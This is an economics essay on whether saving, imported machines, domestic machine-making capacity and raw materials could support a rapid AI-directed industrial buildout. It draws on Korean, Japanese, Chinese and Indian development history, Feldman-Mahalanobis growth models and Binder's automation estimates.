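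### What a worldwide buildout would displace

The world saves and invests roughly a quarter of its output. If AI systems direct a buildout on top of existing investment, and world output is unchanged at first, the money has to come from other investment, consumption, or both. The table shows the two extremes.

| Cost of the buildout, % of world output | Fall in other investment if saving stays at 25% | Saving rate needed to leave other investment alone | Fall in consumption at that saving rate |
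|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 26% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 20% | 30% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 40% | 35% | 13.3% |

A buildout costing 1% of world output would barely reduce other investment. If it cost 10% and total saving stayed at 25%, investment worth 15% of output would be left for the rest of the economy. If the capital there is worth about three years' output and a twentieth of it wears out each year, replacing what wears out would take all 15%. The total stock of houses, roads and ordinary factories would then have to stop growing while the world built its AI-directed factories and power plants.

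Raising the saving rate would be much less painful, and East Asia is a useful precedent. By 1986 Korea saved about 35% of its national product, the rate that the largest buildout in the table requires. It reached that rate without cutting consumption, because income grew faster than spending. The world could raise its saving rate the same way, but more slowly. If world output grew by 3% a year and total consumption stayed flat, the saving rate would rise from 25% to 35% in about five years, although consumption per person would fall slightly as the population grew.

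### What would make people save more

In a small open economy, people who expect to be much richer soon can borrow abroad and start spending early. The world as a whole can't do this because it has no outside lender. Gourinchas and Jeanne note that in a closed economy, faster productivity growth raises investment only if higher interest rates lead people to save more.

Their model gives a rough idea of the rates involved. In its simplest form, households are content to let their consumption grow at a rate *g* when the interest rate *r* satisfies

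1 + *r* = (1 + *g*) ÷ 0.96,

where 0.96 is the weight people put on next year compared with this one. Consumption growth of 1.7% a year then goes with an interest rate of 5.9%, growth of 10% with 14.6%, and growth of 30% with about 35%. Returns that high are conceivable if AI supplies the labour. In the one-good example used to introduce Binder's method, capital earned 44% a year after wear. But everyone else would face the same interest rates, and few governments or homebuyers would start a project financed at 15%.

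People may not respond to interest rates as the model assumes. Collins and Park found no reliable effect of interest rates on Korean household saving between 1965 and 1982. Their evidence comes from bank deposits whose interest often failed to keep up with inflation, so it is a poor guide to how people would respond to rates of 15 or 35%. Still, it suggests that growing incomes would be a more reliable source of saving than higher rates.

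Companies can also save on their owners' behalf by keeping profits instead of paying them out. Suppose, with invented figures, that workers receive 60% of the world's income and save 5% of their share, while companies and their owners receive the other 40% as profits and save 55% of that. Total saving is then 25% of income. If AI raises the profit share to 60% and saving rates stay the same, total saving rises to 35%. However, workers' incomes fall by a third, which would make consumer goods harder to sell.

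Korea's experience gives this some support. In August 1972 an emergency decree cut what companies owed to informal moneylenders, in effect transferring wealth to the borrowers. Corporate saving rose from an average of 5.3% of national product in 1965–71 to 7.5% in 1973–85.

Relying on retained profits also affects who can invest. In Zilibotti's model in *Growing and Slowing Down Like China*, young entrepreneurs can't borrow much, while older ones use past profits to fund larger projects. Keeping established firms in charge therefore raises investment, but it also keeps some bad managers in place. This trade-off suits a country far behind the frontier much better than one near it. Zilibotti thinks China's 2008 stimulus programme kept growth investment-led for too long, and he points to severe excess capacity in steel and cement.

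### How AI companies pay for their investment

The saving identity also works for one sector of an economy:

the sector's investment = its own retained profits + money from everyone else.

Large technology companies have paid for much of their data-centre building with profits from advertising, software and cloud computing, and they also borrow. AI developers without such businesses sell shares and take on debt. Nearly all of this money comes from outside the AI-directed sector, including the technology companies' own cash, which they earned by selling other things to people and human-run firms. In this respect a young AI-directed sector resembles Korea in the 1960s. As long as the sector uses only a small part of the world's saving, a Gulf state's investment fund or a Japanese bank can finance a data centre in Texas without much effect on the world's interest rates.

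Outside money can also stop. Cavallo, Eichengreen and Panizza, in *Can Countries Rely on Foreign Saving for Investment and Economic Development?*, find that large and lasting current-account deficits more often than not end abruptly, with a sharp slowdown in investment. They also find that growth over the whole episode is slower than in countries that rely on their own saving. A sector that invests far more than it earns in profits runs a similar risk, because lenders and shareholders may lose confidence before the profits arrive.

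If the sector came to make up most of the world economy, few outsiders would be left to finance it, and it would have to grow mainly out of its own profits. As in the one-good economy, its growth would depend on the return on capital and the share reinvested. A sector earning 15% a year and reinvesting two thirds of it would grow by 10% a year. To grow by 30% while reinvesting the same share, it would have to earn 45%.

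## What imported machines and know-how contributed

Korea was short of dollars in the 1960s partly because it couldn't make most of the machines it wanted. A country in that position can still invest if it makes something foreigners will buy. Suppose, for illustration, that a loom costs $1,000 and weaves cloth that earns $500 a year abroad, after the mill has paid for cotton, wages and repairs. A mill that spends half of this on more looms can expand by 25% a year, even if nobody in the country knows how to build one. The country is in effect making looms by exporting cloth, which works as long as it is too small to affect the price of either.

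### Who relied on foreign machines

Collins and Park's import share of 38 to 48% covers all Korean investment, including construction. If machinery was half of that investment, which is only an assumption, foreign suppliers could have provided from three quarters to nearly all of the machinery. Their true share was lower, because some of the imports were steel and other materials.

Connolly and Yi (2012), in *How Much of South Korea's Growth Miracle Can be Explained by Trade*, put Korea's imports of capital goods at 4% of manufacturing output in 1963 and 42% in 1995. The 1963 figure is too low because it leaves out the imports that Korea's exports could not pay for.

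Japan made most of its own machines. During its boom it spent about a tenth of its output on imports, mainly raw materials. Even if a quarter of that spending had gone to machines, which is probably too high, machine imports would have been 2.5% of output, while investment was around 30%. China also had a large machine industry before 1978. The share of its machines that came from abroad is harder to measure, because trade statistics count chips and phone parts as machinery, and Chinese factories assembled many of these into goods for export.

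### Investment first, exports second

*Getting interventions right* (Rodrik, 1995) argues that rising investment led to export growth in Korea and Taiwan. Investment rose from about 10% of output in the late 1950s to 30% in 1980 in both countries. Firms needed foreign machines for this, so imports rose, and exports had to rise to pay for them. This is nearly the reverse of the usual account, in which governments devalued their currencies and rewarded exporters, exports took off, and investment and growth followed.

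His best evidence is that the rewards for exporting hardly changed. In Korea, these rewards, including subsidies, were at most 10% higher in 1964–65, when the export boom began, than in the previous couple of years, and lower than in 1959–60. By the mid-1970s, the export share of Korean output was nearly ten times its level in the early 1960s, although exporting had become less profitable relative to other business. Taiwan's exports surged in 1963–64 even though its real exchange rate had moved about 10% against exporters.

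Korea's exports were small at first, at under 5% of output around 1960. Better rewards for exporters also do not always lead to investment. In Turkey, these rewards rose by more than 50% in the early 1980s and exports grew rapidly, but private investment fell.

Rodrik explains how exports could grow without higher rewards for exporting. When a country invests more, its spending shifts from goods it makes, like cloth, to goods it imports, like looms. That leaves more cloth to sell abroad. He attributes the investment to a well-educated workforce and to governments that subsidized and coordinated firms' plans. In 1960, 71% of Koreans could read, while the normal rate for a country that poor was about 31%.

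The evidence on prices is a strong objection to the usual account, but it doesn't prove that investment caused the exports, since the two rose together for most of the period. Rodrik still thinks Korea needed exports to pay for the machines, and that a fairly free trade regime for exporters must therefore have been necessary.

His argument is mildly encouraging for a closed economy, since a boom that starts with profitable investment at home doesn't need foreign demand to set it off.

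### How know-how arrived

Firms and governments bought foreign methods in several ways. Some firms paid for licences to use patented designs or processes. The company that became Sony licensed the transistor from Western Electric, an American manufacturer, in the early 1950s. Other firms hired foreign engineers. Hyundai developed the Pony, the first model of its own, under a former British Leyland executive, with an Italian body design and a Mitsubishi engine.

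A government could build up heavy industry by buying turnkey plants, which a contractor designs, builds and starts up before handing over. China ordered eight large ammonia plants from the American firm M. W. Kellogg in the early 1970s, much as the Soviet Union had bought Western plants forty years earlier. After 1978 China relied more on joint ventures, in which a foreign company and a local one share ownership. One such venture began making Volkswagen cars in Shanghai in the mid-1980s.

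Much of the know-how came with the machines. Rodrik notes that Korea and Taiwan moved from toys and clothes to consumer electronics and semiconductors, and he thinks spending on equipment and education fully paid for the change. But countries that could copy foreign methods did not always use them well. Page estimates that productivity fell between 1960 and 1989 in nearly a third of the low- and middle-income countries he studied.

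### What access to foreign machines was worth

Eaton and Kortum (2001) found in *Trade in Capital Goods* that innovation is concentrated in a few advanced countries, which are also the main exporters of capital goods. Mutreja later found that seven countries made 78% of the equipment in a large sample. Relative to output, rich countries had about six times as much equipment as poor ones, but only 1.7 times as much in buildings and other structures, which each country has to put up itself.

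Eaton and Kortum attribute about a quarter of the productivity differences between countries to the relative price of equipment, and about half of that quarter to trade barriers. Barriers to buying foreign machines would then explain roughly an eighth of the differences, which is a large share for one kind of barrier but leaves most of the gap to other causes.

In the published version of their paper, Connolly and Yi (2015) estimate how much of Korea's catch-up came from trade policy. Between 1963 and 1995, Korean manufacturing output per worker rose from 17% to 40% of the level in the G7, a group of seven large rich economies. Their model includes two benefits of lower tariffs. Each economy can specialize in the goods or stages of production it does best, and cheaper foreign machines encourage Koreans to invest more.

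They simulate three changes. In the early 1960s Korea let exporters import parts and machines duty-free. Its average tariff then fell from 40% in 1962 to 13% in 1989, while G7 tariffs on manufactures fell from 14% to 5%. Together these changes explain 17% of the catch-up. The total was 20% in the 2012 draft, which is more detailed.

| Simulated change | Share of Korea's actual catch-up explained |
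|---|---|
| Duty-free imports for exporters | 10% |
| Korea's general tariff cuts | −5% |
| G7 tariff cuts | 6% |
| All three together | 20% |
| All three, but with no trade in capital goods | 12% |

In the model, Korea's general tariff cuts reduce its relative output per worker because Koreans buy more foreign goods and have to accept lower prices for their exports. Korean consumption still rises. The last two rows show that the three policies achieve about 70% more when countries can trade machines.

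A 2009 version of the paper put the total at up to 32%, so the estimate is sensitive to how the model is built. The American Economic Association's *Can trade policy drive economic development?* (2015), a summary of the published paper, reports that Connolly and Yi regard 17% as a lower bound, because the model leaves out anything Koreans learned by trading. The simulated Korea can also buy foreign machines from the start, though at a higher price, so the 17% doesn't measure what Korea would have lost without them.

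A rough calculation comes closer to that loss. In the model, households keep investing until a machine earns only about 14% of its price each year, so they buy fewer machines when prices are higher. With the model's weight of 0.4 on capital, long-run output in a simple one-good economy is proportional to

(price of capital goods)^(−2/3).

Making its imported machines at home for twice the cost would have raised Korea's overall cost of capital goods by 43%, if imports were 43% of the cost of investment. Output would then have ended up about 21% lower (1.43^(−2/3) ≈ 0.79). Over twenty years, that is a little over one percentage point of growth a year, out of 8 or 9. The loss would have been larger for machines that Korea couldn't have made at any price in 1965.

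### China's growth with a smaller trade share

A country can also come to depend less on other countries as it grows. Kehoe and Xu (2025), in *Openness and Growth*, point out that exports have fallen as a share of Chinese output since 2006, and that China has come to depend less on foreign investment. Mexico's exports rose to more than 40% of its output by 2024, yet China's output per working-age person kept growing faster.

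Across countries between 1986 and 2005, an export share ten percentage points higher was associated with only about half a percentage point more growth a year. After 2006 the relationship turned slightly negative. Kehoe and Xu conclude that openness is an important part of growth policy, but neither necessary nor sufficient at every stage of development.

It isn't certain why China kept growing, but moving into more advanced products, building infrastructure and doing more research may have helped. Research spending rose from about 0.5% of GDP in 1996 to 2.5% in 2021. China's leading exports in 1995 included luggage, shoes and toys. By 2023 they were mostly electronics, machinery, cars and batteries, and China, including Hong Kong, supplied a third of the world's electronics exports.

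This suggests a large country can replace many foreign suppliers with its own over a few decades. It's weaker evidence about growth in a closed economy, because a falling export share doesn't mean China stopped buying foreign machines. Its total trade was still growing, and its factories could order whatever they couldn't yet get at home.

### Replacing the foreign machine-makers

A worldwide buildout of AI-directed industry would start with all the machine-makers that Korea had to buy from, but their capacity, which was large relative to Korea's orders, would not be large relative to the buildout's.

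The suppliers of Korea's machines could easily keep up with its orders. Korean manufacturing grew by 19% a year from 1965 to 1980, while world manufacturing grew by about 5%, according to United Nations figures in Bradford and Branson. Suppose machine-making grew at the same rate as world manufacturing, and Korea began with 0.5% of all machine purchases and increased its purchases by 19% a year. Its extra orders in the first year would have taken up about a fiftieth of the growth in supply. If every country had increased its orders by 19% a year, machine-makers would have had to expand nearly four times as fast as they did.

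Japan is the most encouraging precedent, because it grew by 9% a year, as fast as Korea, while making most of its own machines. But it had built up a machine industry before the Second World War, and its machine-makers could import ore, oil and designs.

Expensive machines would also hurt an AI-directed economy more than they would have hurt Korea. In the calculation for Korea, they lower the level that output eventually reaches. If AI supplies the labour, they lower the growth rate itself for as long as they remain expensive. In the one-good economy used earlier to introduce Binder's method, doubling the resources needed to make machines would cut growth from 44% a year to 19% with everything reinvested, and from about 11% to 2% with a third reinvested.

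### Starting at the frontier

Foreign know-how is harder for a closed economy to replace than foreign machines. Japanese income per head grew 8.1% a year up to 1973. More than five percentage points of that narrowed the income gap with America, and the rest matched America's own growth.

Some of those five points came from giving each worker more machines, and how much to attribute to better methods depends on the accounting method. Better methods make new machines more profitable, so they also lead to more investment. Connolly and Yi, in a 2012 draft, credit that investment to productivity and find that productivity accounts for about 74% of the growth in Korean manufacturing output per worker between 1966 and 1990. Kehoe and Xu use a similar method for China since 1995 and also find that productivity was the main source of growth.

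An AI-directed buildout could make a similar gain by bringing average factories up to the standard of the best, but not if it used the best existing methods from the start. AI systems might spread those methods faster than visiting engineers did, though companies would have reasons to keep their designs from rivals.

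## How long an economy takes to build its own machine-making industry

Korean firms could sell cloth abroad and use the earnings to buy looms. A closed economy has to build its own looms, and if few of its factories make machines, it can't expand any industry quickly. It first has to use those few factories to build more machine-making factories. How long this takes depends mostly on how large the machine-making industry is at the start.

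### Feldman's two kinds of capital

Grigory Feldman, who worked for the Soviet planning agency Gosplan, set out the problem mathematically in *National Income and Its Growth* (1928). He divided an economy's capital into a part that produces consumer goods and a part that produces additions to capital. He assumed no foreign trade and as many workers as the planners wanted, and both assumptions would roughly hold for a worldwide buildout if AI supplied the labour. He also assumed that equipment stays in the industry where it was installed, observing that a rolling mill can't weave cloth and that nobody can build a rolling mill with a loom.

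Domar, in *A Soviet model of growth* (1957), brought the model to the attention of Western economists. Weitzman (1971), in *Shiftable Versus Non-Shiftable Capital*, gives a simple version. Let *M* be the capital that makes machines, meaning capital goods of every kind, and *C* the capital that makes consumer goods. Each unit of capital produces β units of output a year, and a fraction λ of new machines stays in machine making. Then

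new machines a year = β × *M*,

yearly increase in *M* = λ × β × *M*,

yearly increase in *C* = (1 − λ) × β × *M*.

Machine making grows at the rate λ × β, however small it is, and in the long run the whole economy grows at that rate too. But at any moment total capital grows at

β × *M* ÷ (*M* + *C*),

which is slow if machine making has only a small share of the capital.

Weitzman points out that nobody can freely choose the saving rate in such an economy. If people decide to save more, they buy fewer clothes, but clothing factories can't make machines instead, so investment doesn't rise until the machine industry has grown. For the world to raise saving from 25% to 35% of output, the industries that make capital goods would have to grow by 40% relative to output.

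In one of Feldman's examples, capital produces 48.5% of its own value each year. If machine making has a fifth as much capital as consumer goods, both can grow at 8.1% a year. If it has half as much, both can grow at 16.2%. Getting nearly twice the output from the existing machine factories would raise growth almost as much, so Feldman recommended running factories for several shifts a day before enlarging the machine industry.

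### Two starting points

Suppose an economy has capital worth 100. Its machine-making capital produces new machines worth half its own value each year. All the new machines stay in machine making and go into use at once, and nothing wears out. The table compares an economy that starts with 5 of its 100 in machine making with one that starts with 20.

| Year | Machine making, starting at 5 | Total capital | Machine making, starting at 20 | Total capital |
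|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 1 | 8 | 103 | 33 | 113 |
| 2 | 14 | 109 | 54 | 134 |
| 3 | 22 | 117 | 90 | 170 |
| 4 | 37 | 132 | 148 | 228 |
| 5 | 61 | 156 | 244 | 324 |
| 6 | 100 | 195 | 402 | 482 |

Total capital doubles after 2 × ln(1 + 100 ÷ *M*) years, where *M* is the starting amount in machine making. That is about six years if *M* is 5 and about three and a half if *M* is 20. The economy that starts with 5 grows by 3% in its first year and 25% in its sixth, and its second doubling takes only about two years.

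Households get nothing extra in either economy during these years, so planners would want to start adding consumer-goods factories at some point. Weitzman's formula for how long they should put every new machine into machine making is

(1 ÷ β) × ln(desired ratio of *M* to *C* ÷ starting ratio).

If they want half as much capital in machine making as in consumer goods, they should wait 4.5 years in the first economy and 1.4 in the second. After that, both kinds of capital can grow by about 18% a year.

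An economy can shorten the wait by importing machines. Suppose the economy that starts with 5 in machine making exports the output of consumer-goods factories worth 15. It earns 7.5 a year and buys foreign machines, which it also puts into machine making. With the 2.5 its own factories make, it begins with 10 new machines a year, as many as the economy that started with 20. Its capital therefore also doubles in about three and a half years, which is two and a half years sooner than without imports, but its households give up about a sixth of their consumer goods. In a closed economy, giving up those goods would only leave consumer-goods factories idle.

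*Contributions to Indian Economic Analysis* (Bhagwati and Chakravarty, 1969) calls foreign trade an "important escape route" from this problem, but says trade solves it completely only for a country too small to affect world prices.

### India's Second Five-Year Plan

Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis, a physicist who became India's leading statistician, developed the same model independently and used it to prepare the country's plan for 1956 to 1961. India's first plan had treated saving as the main limit on investment. Mahalanobis treated the supply of capital goods as the limit. In his version,

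investment in year *t* = starting investment × (1 + λ × β)^*t*,

where λ is the share of investment that goes into making capital goods and β is the extra yearly output from each unit invested there.

Mahalanobis, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, reports that 36% of investment during India's plan went into capital goods, where each unit invested yielded 0.11 units of output a year, compared with 0.53 in consumer goods. At those values, investment could grow by only 4% a year. If β in the example above were 0.11 instead of 0.5, the economy that started with 5 in machine making would take about 28 years to double its capital. India's figure of 0.11 may be low partly because new steelworks had barely begun producing by the end of the plan.

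The model gives a national income of 129.7 billion rupees for 1960–61, close to the actual 130.1 billion. The match is weaker support for the model than it seems, because Mahalanobis used values for λ and β that the plan had "actually realized", not values chosen beforehand. Income grew by about 3.8% a year, below the roughly 5% he had aimed for.

Bhagwati and Chakravarty criticize how India used the model. Its planners seem to have chosen capital goods' share of investment arbitrarily, and they never measured how far exports could pay for foreign machines instead. Defenders of the emphasis on heavy industry later argued that world demand for Indian exports was stagnant. Bhagwati and Chakravarty suspect this argument was an afterthought, because the plan had examined exports only briefly.

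Two other Indian economists, C. N. Vakil and P. R. Brahmanand, proposed having underemployed farm workers build capital, and feeding them the food they would have eaten on the farm. Bhagwati and Chakravarty object that extra workers aren't enough if making capital goods also takes capital goods. Their objection also applies to AI, since even unlimited AI workers would need robots, cranes and machine tools before they could build a factory.

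### Building ahead of demand

Mahalanobis uses the example of Indian steel to show why planners need to look far ahead. In 1949, Indian officials had almost decided to raise steel capacity from just under one million tons a year to two million. A survey then put current demand at about 1.5 million tons at most, so they left a new million-ton plant out of the first five-year plan. The second plan's factories needed far more steel, which India had to import while it built three large steelworks with Soviet, West German and British help.

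The survey measured demand in an economy that was investing little, but a plan to invest much more would have raised that demand. A company deciding whether to build a transformer factory for an AI-directed buildout faces the same difficulty, because its current orders may be a poor guide to what customers will want once the buildout begins.

Building too early is also risky. War with Pakistan interrupted foreign aid to India in 1965, and two severe droughts followed. Bhagwati and Chakravarty report that industrial investment then went into recession. Machine factories are especially vulnerable to such a recession because they sell mainly to firms that are expanding.

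India imported much of its equipment and ran short of foreign currency within two years of starting the second plan, so its experience isn't a clean test of machine making in a closed economy. The plan does show that putting machine making first doesn't guarantee fast growth if the new factories produce little.

### Binder's estimate of the first doublings

Binder's estimate that an automated economy could double every year applies only once the economy has the right mix of industries. In the second part of his series, he calculates how long the American economy would take to reach that mix after full automation.

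He starts with a simple case. Investors divert a fraction *f* of the economy's output each year to an automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at a rate *g*. If *k* is the amount of capital needed per unit of yearly output, total output doubles after

(1 ÷ *g*) × ln(1 + *g* × *k* ÷ *f*) years.

Binder finds that doubling takes about five years if the new sector receives 13% of output, about the share America invests in physical capital. With 0.1%, it takes only twelve years, because most of the sector's growth comes from its own compounding. But the formula assumes that the existing economy can supply the machines the new sector needs, much as foreign suppliers did for Korea.

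The full model drops that assumption. It divides the economy into 71 industries, and a planner decides how much each should produce and where to install new capital. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows. Output of each good has to cover materials, replacements, new capital and at least as much consumption as today.

Binder uses the turnpike theorem to argue that the planner's final aim hardly matters. On a long journey, a driver usually does best to join a motorway, even if it is slightly out of the way, and leave it near the destination. Similarly, a planner who wants as many shoes as possible in twenty years should first build up the mix of industries that grows fastest, keep to that mix for most of the time, and switch to shoes near the end.

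In the model, the machinery and basic metals industries double within months, because America makes little of either compared with what fast growth requires. Utilities, mainly electricity, take longest to double because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder treats utilities as the best single guide to the size of the economy, since all production uses energy.

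| Binder's assumptions | First doubling of utilities | Further time to the second |
|---|---|---|
| Present working hours, no construction delay, consumption held at today's level | 4.3 years | 1.9 years |
| Plants run round the clock, otherwise the same | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Round the clock, half-year delay, up to 50% of output saved | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| Round the clock, half-year delay, up to 30% saved | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
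| Round the clock, one-year delay, up to 30% saved | 6.7 years | over 3.3 years |

In his later essay, Binder rounds these results to about four years for electricity to double and another two to double again. He expects total output to take several years to double. The number of robots grows from almost none to more than 20 million around the fourth year and to hundreds of millions by the eighth, if plants run round the clock.

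Saving more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up the model economy, because the machine-making industries can't expand any faster. Consumption can't start growing immediately, because several industries already sell all their spare output to households and have none left for expanding all of them at once.

Binder's "four years" depends on running plants round the clock. At present working hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even without construction delays or any rise in consumption. He gives no estimate for present hours with delays, but it would have to be longer. Binder's planner also knows from the first day which industries will be short of capacity, whereas India's steel planners did not. He accepts that investors might take time to respond, though he notes that the economy might already have shifted towards automation and machine making before AI could do every job.

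The world might need less time than America. Private investment is about 18% of American output, while the world invests roughly a quarter of its output, so a larger share of the world's capital is probably in machine making and construction. The model also holds America's net exports fixed, so America keeps importing the machines it now buys abroad, which the world would make itself.

### Why physical goods would cost more at first

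Cheap AI labour would eventually make manufactured goods cheaper, but Binder expects their prices to rise at first. Automated factories would look so profitable that investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Higher prices would bring idle factories back into use, and more people might take factory jobs while the boom lasted.

A small country's extra orders would barely move the price of machines. But suppose everyone raises orders by 20% at once, and machine-makers produce only 0.5% more for each 1% rise in price. By the price formula given earlier, the price then rises by about 40%. Prices would fall as new machine factories opened, but until then hospitals and homebuilders would also pay more for equipment.

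### Converting existing factories

An economy could build its machine-making industry sooner by converting existing factories to make machines. Feldman's model rules this out, which Weitzman considers an exaggeration. Machine tools can't bake bread, but a railway can carry either cement or flour, and a power station can supply either machine works or shoe factories.

Weitzman therefore adds a third group of industries, such as transport, fuel, chemicals and electricity, that serve both consumer-goods factories and machine-makers. Planners could divert electricity from shoe factories to machine-makers, but he finds that this usually isn't worthwhile, because the economy would lose all the shoes to save only the electricity used in making them. In a rough check, even an economy that invests 5% of its output and wants to invest 30% does better to keep its consumer-goods factories running. A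 government preparing for war might accept a larger loss.

In a more drastic test, Binder lets the planner scrap buildings and equipment and reuse their parts. Electricity then doubles at most a few months sooner, even if nothing is lost in the process. Much of America's capital is in houses, shops, offices and hospitals, which are poor sources of parts for power stations, and people are still using most of it.

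His model also lets households postpone buying durable goods, but this has almost no effect because he puts these goods at less than 2% of consumption. That share looks too low, since durable goods such as cars, furniture and appliances make up about a tenth of American household spending, although some of that pays for imports and shops' costs. Halting car production for households could therefore free more capacity than he estimates.

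Car plants are good candidates for making robots. Binder notes that a humanoid robot uses much the same kinds of parts as a car, including motors, batteries, electronics and sensors. Electronics factories could supply control boards and sensors, though a plant that assembles phones can't make advanced chips.

American carmakers made a similar change in 1942, when they switched from civilian cars to military vehicles, weapons and aircraft engines. They could reuse buildings, staff and many general-purpose machine tools, but they needed new specialized equipment. Ford began building a new plant at Willow Run in 1941 to make bombers, and it didn't reach its planned rate of one bomber an hour until 1944. Converting a car plant to make robots would likewise save construction time but add to the demand for machine tools.

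The 71-industry model makes it too easy, in one respect, to convert factories from one product to another. The American tables put air conditioners, farm machinery, turbines and chip-making equipment in one machinery industry, and household appliances in the same industry as power transformers. The model's planner can therefore switch from refrigerators to transformers without changing any equipment, although a real factory would need different tools, testing equipment and skills.

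### The machines with the longest waits

Electrical equipment has some of the longest delivery times. In 2025, buyers of large power transformers commonly waited two to four years, and many companies ordering large gas turbines couldn't expect them until near the end of the decade. These waits affect the industry that already grows most slowly in Binder's model.

Much of the wait for a transformer is time spent in a queue, since building one takes only months. Binder's planner would shorten the queue by enlarging transformer factories before the orders arrived. Real manufacturers are more cautious about expanding, partly because turbine orders collapsed in the early 2000s after a boom in gas-fired power stations.

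Binder estimates that if an economy saves up to half of its output, its utilities take 4.3 years to first double when every construction delay is six months, and 5.8 years when every delay is a year. A wait of several years for power equipment alone could have a similar or larger effect. Firms could avoid some of that wait by using solar panels and batteries, which they can usually install sooner than a large gas plant, but they would still need transformers to connect many solar and battery projects to the grid.

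## Raw materials and China's demand after 2000

Transformers, power lines and factories require a lot of copper, steel and cement. In the 1960s Korea could buy more of all three without raising their prices much. China was in the same position in 1980, but by 2010 it was the largest buyer of most industrial raw materials. China is the only catch-up precedent for what happens when a fast-growing buyer makes up half the market.

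### From a small buyer to half the market

| Material | China's share of world use, about 2000 | About 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Iron ore | roughly 20% | 49% |
| Copper | 12% | nearly 50% |
| Aluminium | 14% | just over 50% |
| Cement | 36% | nearly 60% |
| Coal | 29% | 51% |
| Oil | 6% | 12.5% |

The later shares for iron ore, coal and oil come from the World Bank, and the one for copper is from Morningstar's *Slowing China Spells Weak Copper Outlook*. The coal figure for 2000 is from Coates and Luu, in *China's emergence in global commodity markets*, a paper for the Australian Treasury. The rest are rounded from industry and US Geological Survey statistics.

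China produced only 12% of world output in 2014–16, at market exchange rates, but used half the world's base metals. It used about four times as much metal per dollar of output as the world average because it was building so much. It played a smaller part in the oil market, since vehicles burn most oil and China still had few cars per person. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) expected this to continue, partly because China's new cars used less fuel.

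### Prices and supply

Metal prices rose by 107% and energy prices by 154% between 2000 and 2008, after inflation, according to *The Role of Major Emerging Markets in Global Commodity Demand* (Baffes, Kabundi and colleagues, 2018). Prices collapsed in the financial crisis and then recovered. By 2011 copper cost more than three times as much as in 2000, after inflation.

Producers were slow to respond. Coates and Luu explain that low prices in the late 1980s and 1990s had discouraged exploration and investment, that hardly anyone foresaw the surge in demand, and that mining companies expanded only once high prices seemed likely to last. The world's copper mines increased their annual output by only about a fifth between 2000 and 2011, from about 13 million tonnes to 16 million, while the price tripled. Output rose by another 4 million tonnes in the next five years, as mines planned during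 the boom began to open.

By then Chinese demand was growing more slowly. In July 2015 iron ore cost two-thirds less than at its 2011 high, and most metal markets were still oversupplied, according to the World Bank's *Commodity Markets Outlook* (2015). Copper fell less and still cost over twice its 2000 price.

Aluminium had a much milder price boom, although China's share of the market grew just as fast. In nominal terms, its price rose from about $1,550 a tonne in 2000 to $2,400 in 2011, while copper's rose nearly fivefold. The ore is plentiful and a company can build a smelter in a year or two, so world output nearly doubled, with most of the increase in China.

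A country can have large reserves of a material and still need to import it. China has some of the world's largest coal reserves, but it became the second-largest coal importer. Coates and Luu report that it couldn't expand its mines and railways fast enough to supply its coastal cities.

### How far a large buyer moves the price

The contrast between copper and aluminium comes down to elasticities, which measure how strongly people respond to prices. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which producers raise output when the price rises by 1%, and the demand elasticity is the percentage by which buyers cut back. A simple rule combines them:

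price rise = rise in world demand ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity).

The rise in demand here means the extra amount that people would buy if the price stayed the same. The earlier formula for machine tools gives a slightly larger price rise because it assumes that the growing country would buy its extra machines at any price, whereas here the growing country, like other buyers, buys less as the price rises.

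Suppose the two elasticities add up to 0.5. If a buyer with 2% of the market wants 10% more, it adds 0.2% to world demand and raises the price by 0.4%. If a buyer with half the market wants twice as much, it adds 50% to world demand and raises the price by 100%.

The second answer is only rough, because elasticities describe small changes. If they stayed constant all the way up, the price would rise by 125%, since 1.5^(1 ÷ 0.5) is 2.25. But elasticities aren't constant. They are larger over longer periods, because mines already working at full capacity can barely produce more this year at any price but can expand over ten years, and buyers need time to find substitutes. Baffes and colleagues cite estimates that a 1% rise in the oil price cuts demand by 0.11% in the short run and 0.43% in the long run. For metals, they cite demand elasticities of about 0.7 for aluminium, 0.4 for copper and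 0.2 or less for zinc and tin.

China's boom is a crude test of the rule. Its use of copper, zinc, aluminium and lead rose by 330% between 2001 and 2011, according to *Regularized Estimation of High-dimensional Factor-Augmented Vector Autoregressive (FAVAR) Models* (2019), a statistics paper that uses commodity prices as an example. China began with about a tenth of the world's metal use, so this added roughly a third to world demand. If the elasticities add up to 0.5, the price should have risen by about 66%. Metal prices doubled by 2008, which is the same order of magnitude. The comparison can't be more precise than that because 0.5 is an illustrative value and many other things changed over the decade.

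### How much of the boom came from China

China accounted for 83% of the growth in the world's metal use between 1996 and 2016, according to Baffes and colleagues. Metal prices probably could not have doubled without China's growing use. But the 83% figure overstates how much of the new demand originated in China, because factories were moving there from elsewhere. The World Bank's *Commodity Markets* reports that China gained share mainly from rich countries, whose share of metal use fell steeply. Some of the copper that American manufacturers would once have bought went into air conditioners made in China for American homes.

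Columbia Business School's *China Effect and Future Commodity Prices* makes the same point about exports, and adds a better one about timing. Between 2001 and 2006 China's demand for copper grew steadily, by about 20% a year, while copper prices fell by 30% in some years and rose by 150% in others. Steady growth in demand can't explain those swings, so speculation, stockpiling and supply interruptions must have mattered too. This is a good argument about the swings, but it doesn't explain why the average price was so much higher after 2005 than before.

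Economists have also tried to isolate China's effect on commodity prices statistically. *China's Footprint in Global Commodity Markets*, an International Monetary Fund note by Kolerus, N'Diaye and Saborowski (2016), estimates that a 1% rise in Chinese industrial output raises metal and fuel prices by 5 to 7% within a year. Lodge (2024) finds that unexpected changes in the Chinese economy now move some commodity prices more than those in the American economy do.

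The estimate of 5 to 7% looks too large to be the effect of Chinese purchases alone. China accounts for an eighth of the oil market, so 1% more Chinese demand raises world demand by about 0.125%. For that to raise the price by 5%, the elasticities of supply and demand would have to add up to 0.025, far below even the short-run figure for oil demand. Traders probably take good news from China as a sign of more growth to come, there and elsewhere. The estimate also can't apply to growth that everyone expects, because metal prices did not double every year in the early 2000s, when Chinese industrial output grew by about 15% a year.

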